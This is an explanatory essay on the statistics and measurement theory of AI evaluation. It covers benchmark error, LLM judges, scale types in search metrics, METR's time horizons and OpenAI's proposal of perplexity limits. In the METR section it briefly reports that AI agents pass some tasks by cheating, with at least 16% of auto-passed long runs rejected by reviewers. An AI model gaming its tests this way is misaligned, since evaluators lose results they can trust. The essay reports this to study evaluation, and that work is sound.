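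If two systems each score around 80% on separate sets of 500 items, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, √2 times that of either score alone. The scores therefore need to differ by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Detecting a one-point difference this way would require more than 12,000 items per system.

Testing both systems on the same items usually helps, because hard items then hurt both. If d is the share of items that exactly one system gets right, and δ is the difference in accuracy, the standard error of the difference is

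$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

Suppose system A scores 80% and system B scores 83% on the same 500 items, a difference of 15 items. If only B is right on 30 items and only A is right on 15, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, and B's 3-point lead is probably real. If those counts are 60 and 45, the standard error is 2.0 points, and the same lead could easily be luck. Readers who see only the two accuracies cannot tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to publish results for individual items.

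These calculations assume that the 500 items are a sample from a larger population of similar items. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarises the institute's statistical guidance, explains that the usual standard error is valid for accuracy on that larger population but too large for accuracy on the benchmark itself. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the kind of question it contains. Rerunning the test reduces only the error that comes from randomness in a model's answers. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each item correctly, ten runs cut the standard error from 1.8 points to about 0.6, but if it always fails the same 100 items and passes the other 400, rerunning doesn't reduce the error.

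Most models fall between these extremes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the two sources of variation by fitting a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is and how able each AI system is. This often gives narrower confidence intervals, but it relies on more assumptions, which evaluators need to check against the data.

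Averages can hide differences in how results vary. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models' results varied more from question to question but were more consistent when they faced the same question again. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, their results varied less from question to question but were less consistent on repeated questions. Adding questions would therefore do more for the precision of the table score, and adding repetitions would do more for that of the logic score.

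### Models as judges

When no simple rule can score an answer, evaluators often ask a language model to grade it, which adds another source of variation. In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) ran several such metrics five times with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The scores had a standard deviation below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they consider stable enough for practical use. It probably is for an average over many texts, where random errors largely cancel out. For a single text, however, if the standard deviation is close to 0.05, it would not be unusual for two runs to differ by more than 0.1. LLM-FACETS flags answers as risky if they score below 0.7 for faithfulness to their sources, so an answer near that line could pass on one run and fail on the next.

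Replacing the judge is a bigger problem, because a new judge may be consistently stricter or more lenient, and averaging doesn't remove that shift. Herserant and Guigue tested G-Eval, a metric that uses a language model to grade summaries, with two open models in place of the original GPT-4. With Gemma 3, its correlation with human ratings of coherence was 0.55, close to the published value of 0.57. With Qwen 2.5, the larger of the two models, it was 0.38. For fluency, the published correlation was 0.44, but it was about zero with both replacements.

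These were different models, not versions of the same one, so a routine update would probably make a smaller difference. Differences in the prompt might also explain part of the gap. But the results show that the name "G-Eval" doesn't fully describe a metric unless the judge model is also given.

Evaluators who use a company's hosted model don't fully control this part of the metric, since the company can alter or withdraw it. Suppose last year's system scored 78 with the old judge and this year's scores 81 with a new one. If the new judge gives last year's saved outputs 82, the apparent improvement of three points is really a decline of one, at least according to the new judge. Evaluators can make this check only if they kept the outputs. They can also use an open model and store a copy, which keeps the judge the same but also preserves its faults. (Whether a judge agrees with people is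 a separate question.)

### Equally accurate instruments can disagree

Žliobaitė argues in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) that models trained as measuring instruments can disagree, much as early thermometers did. The usual tests check a model's accuracy, how well its stated uncertainty matches its errors, and its robustness to noise. Two models can do equally well on all of these tests and still give systematically different readings.

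Suppose one thermometer reads 2 degrees too high on cold days and 2 degrees too low on hot days, and another does the reverse. Both have the same average error, but their readings differ by 4 degrees on every cold or hot day.

Žliobaitė demonstrated this with public data from air-quality sensors. Two simple models estimated the temperature from different but overlapping sets of sensors. On data from a later period, the models had errors of similar size and similar results on the other standard tests. But the gap between their estimates changed systematically with the temperature, which random noise would not explain.

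Žliobaitė proposes measurement stability as a requirement. A measurement is stable if any two models that a training procedure could legitimately have produced give equivalent readings for the same observation, in every setting where the quantity keeps its meaning. The models might differ, for instance, in the data sample or the set of sensors used to train them. Nobody can establish stability by testing one model, however thoroughly. Žliobaitė recommends training several and preferring a procedure whose models agree, even if they are slightly less accurate.

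Žliobaitė concludes that when models disagree, the measurement is not well defined. That seems too strong for temperature, because people can use a good thermometer to find which model is wrong at which temperatures, and then correct it. The argument is stronger for trained translation metrics such as COMET. Two versions of such a metric could match human ratings equally well on average while one favours literal translations and the other fluent ones. No instrument comparable to a thermometer could settle which is right. Models trained on the same ratings may also share the same errors, so agreement between them doesn't prove that they are accurate.

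### What a definition can settle

A theory helps most when a metric's name doesn't fully specify how to calculate it. ROUGE doesn't come with an account of what makes a summary good, so it gives no reason to treat "dog" and "dogs" as the same word or as different words, and the score depends on the software package's default. The term "recall" doesn't specify whether a tumour that appears on two scans counts once or twice. A hospital that has decided to value each patient whose cancer it catches has a reason to count the tumour once, and can write that rule into its definition of recall.

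A metric with a sound theoretical basis can produce inconsistent numbers. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, has a clear mathematical meaning, yet Batzner and colleagues got 5.5 or 8.8 for the same model and text, depending on whether the software averaged over words or over the smaller units the model processes. A metric with little theory behind it can also be highly repeatable. Lucas and colleagues rewrote BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore in another programming language, and their results matched those of standard packages to within 0.00001, but this agreement doesn't make BLEU a better measure of translation quality.

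Many of the errors in this section were unrelated to what the metric meant. SentSim's code read the wrong column, and pandas reordered the rows in a product-matching evaluation. Theories of translation quality and product matching would not have revealed these errors. Researchers found them because they could inspect the code and the individual items.

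## Which calculations a metric's scale allows

Most published scores are averages over test items, and teams usually compute them without asking whether it makes sense to add the item scores. Some numbers can't be meaningfully averaged, such as telephone codes. Measurement theorists have worked out which calculations make sense for which kinds of number, but researchers who study search engines still disagree about whether some of their most common averages make sense.

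### Rods and scale types

Much of this work belongs to the representational theory of measurement, which Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, explain with the example of rods. People can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, and they can join rods end to end. Neither operation involves numbers. Measuring length means giving each rod a number φ so that the numbers mirror both operations:

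$$a \succ b \iff \varphi(a) > \varphi(b), \qquad \varphi(a \circ b) = \varphi(a) + \varphi(b)$$

Here ≻ means "is longer than" and ∘ means joining end to end.

Squaring every length would keep the rods in the right order but would not preserve sums. Rods of length 1 and 2 would get the numbers 1 and 4, which add up to 5, but the rod made by joining them end to end would get 9. Only multiplying every length by the same positive number, as in a change from metres to feet, preserves both the order and the sums.

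A change of numbers that preserves everything they mirror is a permissible transformation. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four types of scale, which differ in the transformations they permit:

| Scale | What the numbers mirror | Permissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things belong to the same class | Any one-to-one relabelling | A model's type of architecture |
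| Ordinal | Also their order | Any increasing function | Pain rated from 1 to 10 |
| Interval | Also the relative size of differences | ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Also ratios | ax, with a > 0 | Length |

A patient who rated their pain as eight yesterday and four today is in less pain, but a doctor can't conclude that the pain has halved. Similarly, early mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed on which of two rooms was warmer, but not on how much warmer it was.

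A statement is meaningful, in the technical sense, if every permissible transformation leaves it true or leaves it false. A false statement can therefore be meaningful, such as "A Chihuahua is three times as tall as a Great Dane", which is false in both metres and feet. Ferrante and colleagues also give an example with two sets of Celsius temperatures: 2, 2, 4, 8 and 36 for Paris, and 1, 2, 4, 15 and 34 for Rome. The mean is lower in Paris (10.4 against 11.2), and remains lower in Fahrenheit. The geometric mean is higher in Paris in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27) but lower in Fahrenheit (46.7 against 48.2). Comparing the ordinary means is therefore meaningful, but comparing the geometric means is not. On an ordinal scale, a permissible transformation can reverse even a comparison of ordinary means.

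### Two search engines

Suppose two search systems each answer two queries, and each query has one relevant result. System A lists that result first for one query and fourth for the other, while system B lists it second both times. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, or zero if the list has none. Researchers usually report its average over all queries, the mean reciprocal rank.

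| | Positions | Mean reciprocal rank (higher is better) | Mean rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 and 4 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| System B | 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

A wins on one average and B on the other, although both averages use the same positions and treat an earlier answer as better. If all we know is that earlier is better, "A is better on average" is not meaningful. Some comparisons hold however we value the positions, as long as earlier ones count for more. For example, a system with the answer at positions 1 and 2 would always beat B.

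To compare A with B, let v(d) be the usefulness of a list that has the answer at position d. A's average is higher exactly when

$$v(1) - v(2) > v(2) - v(4)$$

A is better if moving the answer from first to second place hurts users more than moving it from second to fourth. Under reciprocal rank, these losses are 0.5 and 0.25. Under mean rank, they are 1 and 2. Which metric is closer to the truth depends on how much each drop affects users.

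### The case for equal steps

In 2017 Norbert Fuhr put averaging reciprocal rank first on a list of common mistakes in search evaluation. Fuhr objected that the score falls by 0.5 when the correct answer moves from first to second place, and by the same amount when it drops out of the results from second place.

Ferrante and colleagues extended the criticism to most popular search metrics, arguing that their possible values are unevenly spaced and so can't form an interval scale. They propose calculating every score a metric could give a list of a given length, sorting these scores, and replacing each with its position in the order. For example, NDCG, a metric that gives credit for every relevant result but less for those further down, has eight possible values for a list of three results: 0, 0.235, 0.296, 0.469, 0.531, 0.704, 0.765 and 1. Replacing these with their positions, scaled to run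 from 0 to 1, gives 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1.

With lists of ten results, reciprocal rank has eleven possible values. The replacement scores first place as 1, second as 0.9, fourth as 0.7 and no answer as 0. System A then averages 0.85 and system B 0.9, so B wins, as it did on mean rank.

On several standard test collections, replacing the original scores with evenly spaced ones changed, on average, about 25% of the decisions about which systems differ significantly, give or take 11 points. Some significant differences disappeared, and new ones appeared.

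The 25% is the number of changed pairs divided by the number of pairs that originally differed significantly, not by all pairs. If 400 of 1,000 pairs differ significantly at first and 100 decisions change, the figure is 25%, although only 10% of all decisions changed.

This shows that the spacing of scores matters in practice. It doesn't show that the new decisions are better, because the comparison included no independent evidence of which systems served users better. Switching from reciprocal rank to another ordinary metric, such as precision, would also change some decisions. And if usefulness does fall as one over rank, the remedy's changes to decisions based on reciprocal rank are errors.

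### Professors' salaries

Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, defends scales with unequal steps using the example of a university that pays its four grades of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The grades are ordinal, so they can't be averaged, but the professors' pay can. If the university has one, four, three and two professors in these grades, it pays them $8,250 a week, or $825 each on average. This average is valid despite the unequal steps between grades, because each number is what the university actually pays. A university with a different pay scale would get a different average, which would also be valid.

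The same could hold for search. Moffat imagines a company whose market research finds that users would pay 1 cent for a list if its first relevant result is in first place, half a cent if it is in second, a third of a cent if it is in third and a quarter of a cent if it is in fourth. In a sample of ten searches, the first relevant result comes first five times, second once, third three times and fourth once. The company can expect to earn 6.75 cents from these searches, or 0.675 cents per search, and their mean reciprocal rank is also 0.675.

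Moffat concludes that unequal steps are sound when an external reason fixes each value. For search, that reason is usefulness to the user. Users may lose as much when the answer drops from first to second place as when it drops from second place out of the results entirely. Equal steps are odd too, because they make a fall from 99th to 100th place as bad as a fall from first to second.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr answered in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) that having a reason for the numbers doesn't guarantee an interval scale. The formal definition includes a solvability condition. Roughly, if one difference is smaller than another, there must be an object that marks off the smaller difference within the larger one. The step from $750 to $850 is larger than the step from $700 to $750, so there would have to be a grade at $800. There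 isn't one, so the salaries are not an interval scale and, in their words, "means cannot be computed". They also object that Moffat uses "meaningful" in its everyday sense, not its technical one. Their remedy keeps the order that a metric's assumptions about users give to the lists, and it makes statements about averages invariant. They don't claim that it makes those assumptions more defensible.

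Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, applies this argument to salaries. Eight professors on the same pay scale earn $812.50 on average. Nicola Ferro confirmed by email the view that computing this average is inappropriate once we know that no other salary levels exist. Moffat infers that, on this view, averaging would become acceptable if the university introduced bonuses that made $800, $900 and $950 possible, even if none of the eight received one. Moffat also compares the mean to the balance point of a beam with weights on it, which exists wherever the weights sit.

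Moffat is right about the salaries. The solvability condition helps theorists construct a scale when they have only comparisons between objects, but dollars already have a scale because people can add them. Four rods of 70, 75, 85 and 100 centimetres have an average length whether or not an 80-centimetre rod exists. Ferrante and colleagues come close to saying this when they defend a different metric. They point out that nobody makes a separate scale of length for a region with only small trees.

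Their remedy also makes the result depend on where the evaluator cuts off the lists. Suppose system C puts the answer first for one query and never finds it for another, while system D puts it fifth both times. If the lists have five results, the evenly spaced scores average 0.5 for C and 0.2 for D. If they have ten, C still averages 0.5 but D averages 0.6 and ranks higher. Mean reciprocal rank is 0.5 for C and 0.2 for D in both cases.

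But the salary example doesn't justify reciprocal rank. A university has payroll records, whereas Moffat's market research is imaginary, and researchers would have to carry it out to learn whether usefulness falls as one over rank. Moffat adds in a later paper that search scores form a ratio scale because a useless list has a natural score of zero. That doesn't show how the scores should be spaced either, since the evenly spaced version also gives a useless list zero. Moffat is no great fan of reciprocal rank, and mainly wants researchers to be free to use it once they have made a plausible case that it suits their users.

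Giner (2023), in *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures*, takes neither side and suggests that Ferrante and colleagues and Moffat start from different theories of measurement. Ferrante and colleagues rely on the representational theory, while Moffat's position resembles operationalism, the view that a measurement gets its meaning from the procedure that produces it. Giner then develops the representational side, defining the gap between two result lists as the number of possible lists between them. Under this definition, an interval scale does need equal steps. But that number doesn't measure how much more useful one list is than the other, so someone who cares about usefulness has little reason to accept the definition.

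The dispute has affected peer review. According to Moffat, senior reviewers for the 2023 European Conference on Information Retrieval received guidelines that described reciprocal rank as "difficult to interpret as interval scale" and treated an interval scale as a requirement for averaging. The 2025 survey *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* still recommends reciprocal rank when only the first relevant item matters.

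Moffat and Joel Mackenzie have proposed avoiding assumptions about the spacing of scores by comparing two lists only when one is at least as good on any plausible view of users, for example because it has more relevant results and has them earlier. This leaves some pairs undecided, such as two lists of five results where one has relevant results in the first two places and the other has them in the last three. Reciprocal rank also has a weakness that even spacing would not fix. *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023) shows that it produces many ties among strong systems, since every list with a relevant result in first place scores 1.

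### What would show that usefulness falls as one over rank

Moffat points to experiments by Sakai and Zeng, who showed people two result lists side by side and asked which was more relevant to the query. These experiments can show whether a metric puts lists in the right order. They are less helpful for checking the spacing between scores, because a person who prefers earlier answers will make the same choices whether usefulness falls as one over rank or in equal steps.

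To find the spacing, researchers could ask people to choose between search engines instead of single lists. If usefulness is one over rank, an engine that always puts the answer second is exactly as good as one that puts it first half the time and otherwise fails. An engine that always puts it third is as good as one that puts it first in a third of searches and fails in the rest. If most people clearly preferred the dependable engine, reciprocal rank would be wrong for them. (Choices like these leave the zero and unit of the scale free, as with Celsius, but that doesn't affect which average is higher.)

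Records of what users do could also help. If half of users give up after one useless result, a third of the rest after a second, a quarter of those who remain after a third, and so on, the share who reach position d is 1/d. Mean reciprocal rank is then the share of searches in which the user finds the answer. Search companies could check this pattern against their logs, although clicks alone don't show which results a person has read.

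If instead everyone keeps reading until they find the answer and spends ten seconds on each result, the time lost is proportional to the rank. A search then takes 25 seconds on average with system A and 20 with system B, so mean rank is the better guide. A lawyer looking for a particular judgment may well behave like this, while someone checking a shop's opening hours may give up quickly. Evidence about one group wouldn't justify using the same metric for the other.

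### Averaging across benchmarks

Leaderboards often average scores from several benchmarks, and the same problem arises. Take two models that have sat a general knowledge exam and a harder mathematics contest:

| | Exam | Contest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Model Y | 80% | 38% | 59% |

Each score has a clear meaning on its own, as the share of questions the model got right. Averaging the two treats a point on the exam as equal to a point on the contest, and nothing in either benchmark justifies that.

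Multiplying all the scores on one benchmark by a constant doesn't change which model has the higher geometric mean. But the ranking can depend on whether the scores are accuracies or error rates, even though both have a natural zero. X has error rates of 10% and 70% on the two benchmarks, and Y has 20% and 62%. Y has the higher geometric mean accuracy, 55% to 52%, but X has the lower geometric mean error rate, 26% to 35%.

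The result can also depend on how the questions are divided into benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to average scores from many benchmarks, and acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would in effect double its weight. The same is true of a simple average. If the organisers published the contest as two halves, and each model's score was the same on both, X would average 50% and Y 52%.

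Some researchers average ranks as well as scores. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) does both and finds similar results for the models it covers. But average ranks treat a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 20, and they depend on which other models are included. Suppose X beats Y on two benchmarks and loses to it on a third. X's average rank is 1.33 and Y's is 1.67. Then two new models are added that do worse than both on the first two benchmarks but finish between Y and X on the third. X's average rank is now 2 while Y's is still 1.67, so Y ranks ahead of X even though neither model's scores have changed.

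*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats the problem as an election in which metrics are the voters and models are the candidates. It argues that averaging requires the differences between scores to be meaningful, which they aren't for ordinal criteria such as interpretability. Voting requires only an order, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can have all of a small set of desirable properties for every possible pattern of votes. *Beyond Arrow* therefore looks at ways to restrict these patterns so that a satisfactory rule can exist. Even then, a rule that uses only the order ignores how far one model is ahead of another, which may be what a buyer most wants to know.

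Ratings are a harder case than accuracy, because a single rating may already be ordinal. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards routinely average ratings as if the steps between them were equal, which can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, and that collecting more data doesn't correct this. Its alternative is the many-facet Rasch model, which relates P(k), the probability that a judge gives an answer rating k, to the probability of the next rating down:

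$$\ln \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - (\delta + \alpha + \tau_k)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, δ the item's difficulty and α the judge's severity. Because the formula accounts for severity, a model with a lenient judge gains no advantage. The thresholds τ describe how hard it is to reach each successive rating, and they don't have to be evenly spaced. Perrier classifies ability scores from this family of statistical models as an interval scale, since their zero is arbitrary. But the scale's equal steps come from the formula the statistician chose, so they are only as credible as that formula.

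Averages can also mislead when systems haven't taken the same tests. If Y had skipped the contest, its average would be 80%, far above X's 60%. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) uses simulations to show that averaging can produce misleading rankings when each system has results for only some items and the items differ in difficulty. Averaging works well for GLUE, a set of language tasks on which every system has complete results.

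Even with complete results, a total can leave out what a buyer needs to know. *AI Cartography* (2026) proves that when answers depend on more than one ability, two systems can have the same total but different strengths. A model that scored 60% on both the exam and the contest would tie with X overall but score twice as high on the contest.

An average across benchmarks is easiest to defend when its weights have the kind of external reason Moffat asks for. Suppose a firm knows that 70% of its requests resemble the exam questions and 30% resemble the contest problems. With these weights, X scores 72% and Y about 67%. Each score estimates the share of the firm's requests that the model would get right, provided the requests resemble the benchmark questions closely enough. A firm with the opposite mix would get 48% for X and about 51% for Y, and should choose Y.

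## Metrics measured in hours, money or bits

A firm that expects model X to handle 72% of its requests can check later by counting the successes. A metric with a physical unit allows more checks, because the quantity also exists outside the test. Suppose a radiologist takes three minutes to read a scan, and the hospital decides that nobody needs to read the 920 scans that the tumour program clears. The program then saves 46 hours per thousand scans. The hospital can compare this figure with its staff's timesheets or with the hours that a new booking system would save, and at $150 an hour it can convert the saving into $6,900. It couldn't make these comparisons or work out the money saved from an F1 of 0.62 alone.

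But the 46 hours leave out the ten missed tumours, and a program that marked every scan as clear would save 50 hours. The unit makes clear what the number counts, but the hospital still has to decide whether it should care about that.

### Hours: METR's time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) argues that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear and proposes expressing ability in human working time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes.

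The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

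Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time t:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(\ln t - \ln h)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When t equals h, the probability is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be 7.5 minutes.

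A model's success rate at other task lengths also depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. The success rate would then be 2 to the power of −t/h, where t is the time a person would need and h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A model with the same two-hour horizon would complete 80% of 39-minute tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks.

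A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

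### How long the horizons are now

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, and by October 2026 METR's fit for the years after 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The estimates for individual models are much less certain. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, at about 14.5 hours, then revised this to about 12 hours after correcting a mistake in the statistical fitting. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses, and that the best models now pass nearly everything. If a model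 rarely fails, the data contain little information about the task length at which it would fail half the time.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cheating also makes performance on long tasks harder to measure. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the automatic scoring had passed.

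The trend is more robust than the individual values. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models, and the new horizons generally fell within the old confidence intervals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis from November, took account of uncertainty in the human times. It found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours would then become about 5 or 28 hours.

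The logarithm explains this difference. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should, every task would look twice as long and every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger contractors took on the harder tasks, which could cause such an error. If they did, their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and METR would have understated how fast horizons are growing.

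### Whose hours, and which tasks

Measuring tasks in hours works only if everyone agrees on whose time is being measured. METR's contractors come to each task with little background, whereas an engineer who has worked on a program for years may fix it in a fraction of the time. METR therefore thinks its task lengths are probably too long for a professional doing equivalent work, and advises people to think of a new hire or a freelancer. METR also averages only successful attempts, which biases the lengths in the other direction because the people who failed might have needed much longer. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

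An hour of human time also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time is a ratio scale, so one horizon can be ten times as long as another, but it doesn't follow that the AI is ten times as able. If a model improved steadily, its time horizon would grow faster between 2 and 30 minutes than on either side of that range.

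Extrapolations depend on both the doubling time and the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if the trend held and the results carried over to real software work, AI systems would within five years automate many tasks that take people a month. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 6.5 doublings from o3's 110 minutes. Those doublings would take nearly four years at seven months each, or 2.3 years at 129 days each. Starting from Opus 4.6, at the faster rate, reaching a one-month horizon would take 21 months if the model's horizon was 5.3 hours, and less than six months if it was 66 hours.

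METR defends the exponential curve on the grounds that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that nothing since has suggested a slowdown. This is a fair reason to draw the curve through the existing points, but a weaker one for extending it to month-long tasks, which may depend on abilities that shorter tasks hardly test, such as noticing in the third week that the original plan was wrong.

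### Bits: log loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the model's log loss on it is −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs three. For a text with N tokens and B bytes, the usual measures are

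$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{L}, \qquad \text{bits per byte} = \frac{N L}{B}$$

Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) calls perplexity the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Log loss can be read as a measure of information or as an average loss over many possible decisions.

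A compression program can use a model's predictions to store a text in almost exactly as many bits as the model's total log loss on that text, as long as the recipient has the same model. Anyone can therefore check a log loss reported in bits by compressing the text and looking at the file size.

Perplexity is an average per token, however, and models divide text differently. Take two models on the same text:

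| | Perplexity | Bits per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 3.58 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 16 | 4.00 | 5 | 0.80 |

B is the better predictor, even though A has the lower perplexity. A text of one million bytes compresses to about 112,000 bytes with A's predictions and 100,000 with B's. B's perplexity is higher only because each of its tokens covers more text, which leaves more to predict per token. Batzner and colleagues' two perplexities for the same text, 5.5 and 8.8, imply the same total number of bits if the text has about 1.28 tokens per word.

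### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. As a safety policy, the post also proposes that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

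Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of test data from the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If both models split the code into the same tokens, the model at 0.76 needs about 16% fewer bits than GPT-4 to encode it, whatever the base of the logarithm.

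Two days later METR published an analysis of the 13 models in the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

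A measurement artefact could explain part of this pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the published numbers may not correct for this change. If the new tokens were 5% longer, a loss of 0.91 would become 0.96 with no change in bits per byte. That would hide some of the progress after GPT-4, making the flat part of the curve look flatter. It would not produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and newer models may do better on it simply because their training includes more code.

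The fall may also be real but of little use for predicting the future. Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the March 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the recent fall is steep because OpenAI was catching up. Averaged over 2022 to 2026, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is roughly 0.06 a year, well below the recent rate but almost three times the earlier one. The same data from other laboratories would help test this explanation, since they are unlikely to have had the same delay. Anthropic published its own curve in December.

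### What a fall in loss means for ability

Log loss gives every token equal weight, but most of what people want from a model may depend on a few tokens. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens and only one contains the decisive idea. A new model that raises the probability of that token from 1% to 64% reduces the total loss by six bits, or 0.006 bits per token. Another model that instead raises the probability of every token from 50% to 51% reduces the loss by 0.029 bits per token, almost five times as much, and may be no better at mathematics. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

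Loss also measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for solving problems and following instructions, and can make it far more useful without improving its predictions. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and could do much more. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal, Kaplan (2026) therefore calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

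凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports one of Kaplan's comparisons, in which loss and capability scores rank two models differently. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. These comparisons rely on a score that has no physical unit. To find out whether fewer bits mean more ability, researchers need some other measure of ability, and any flaws in that measure can affect their conclusions.

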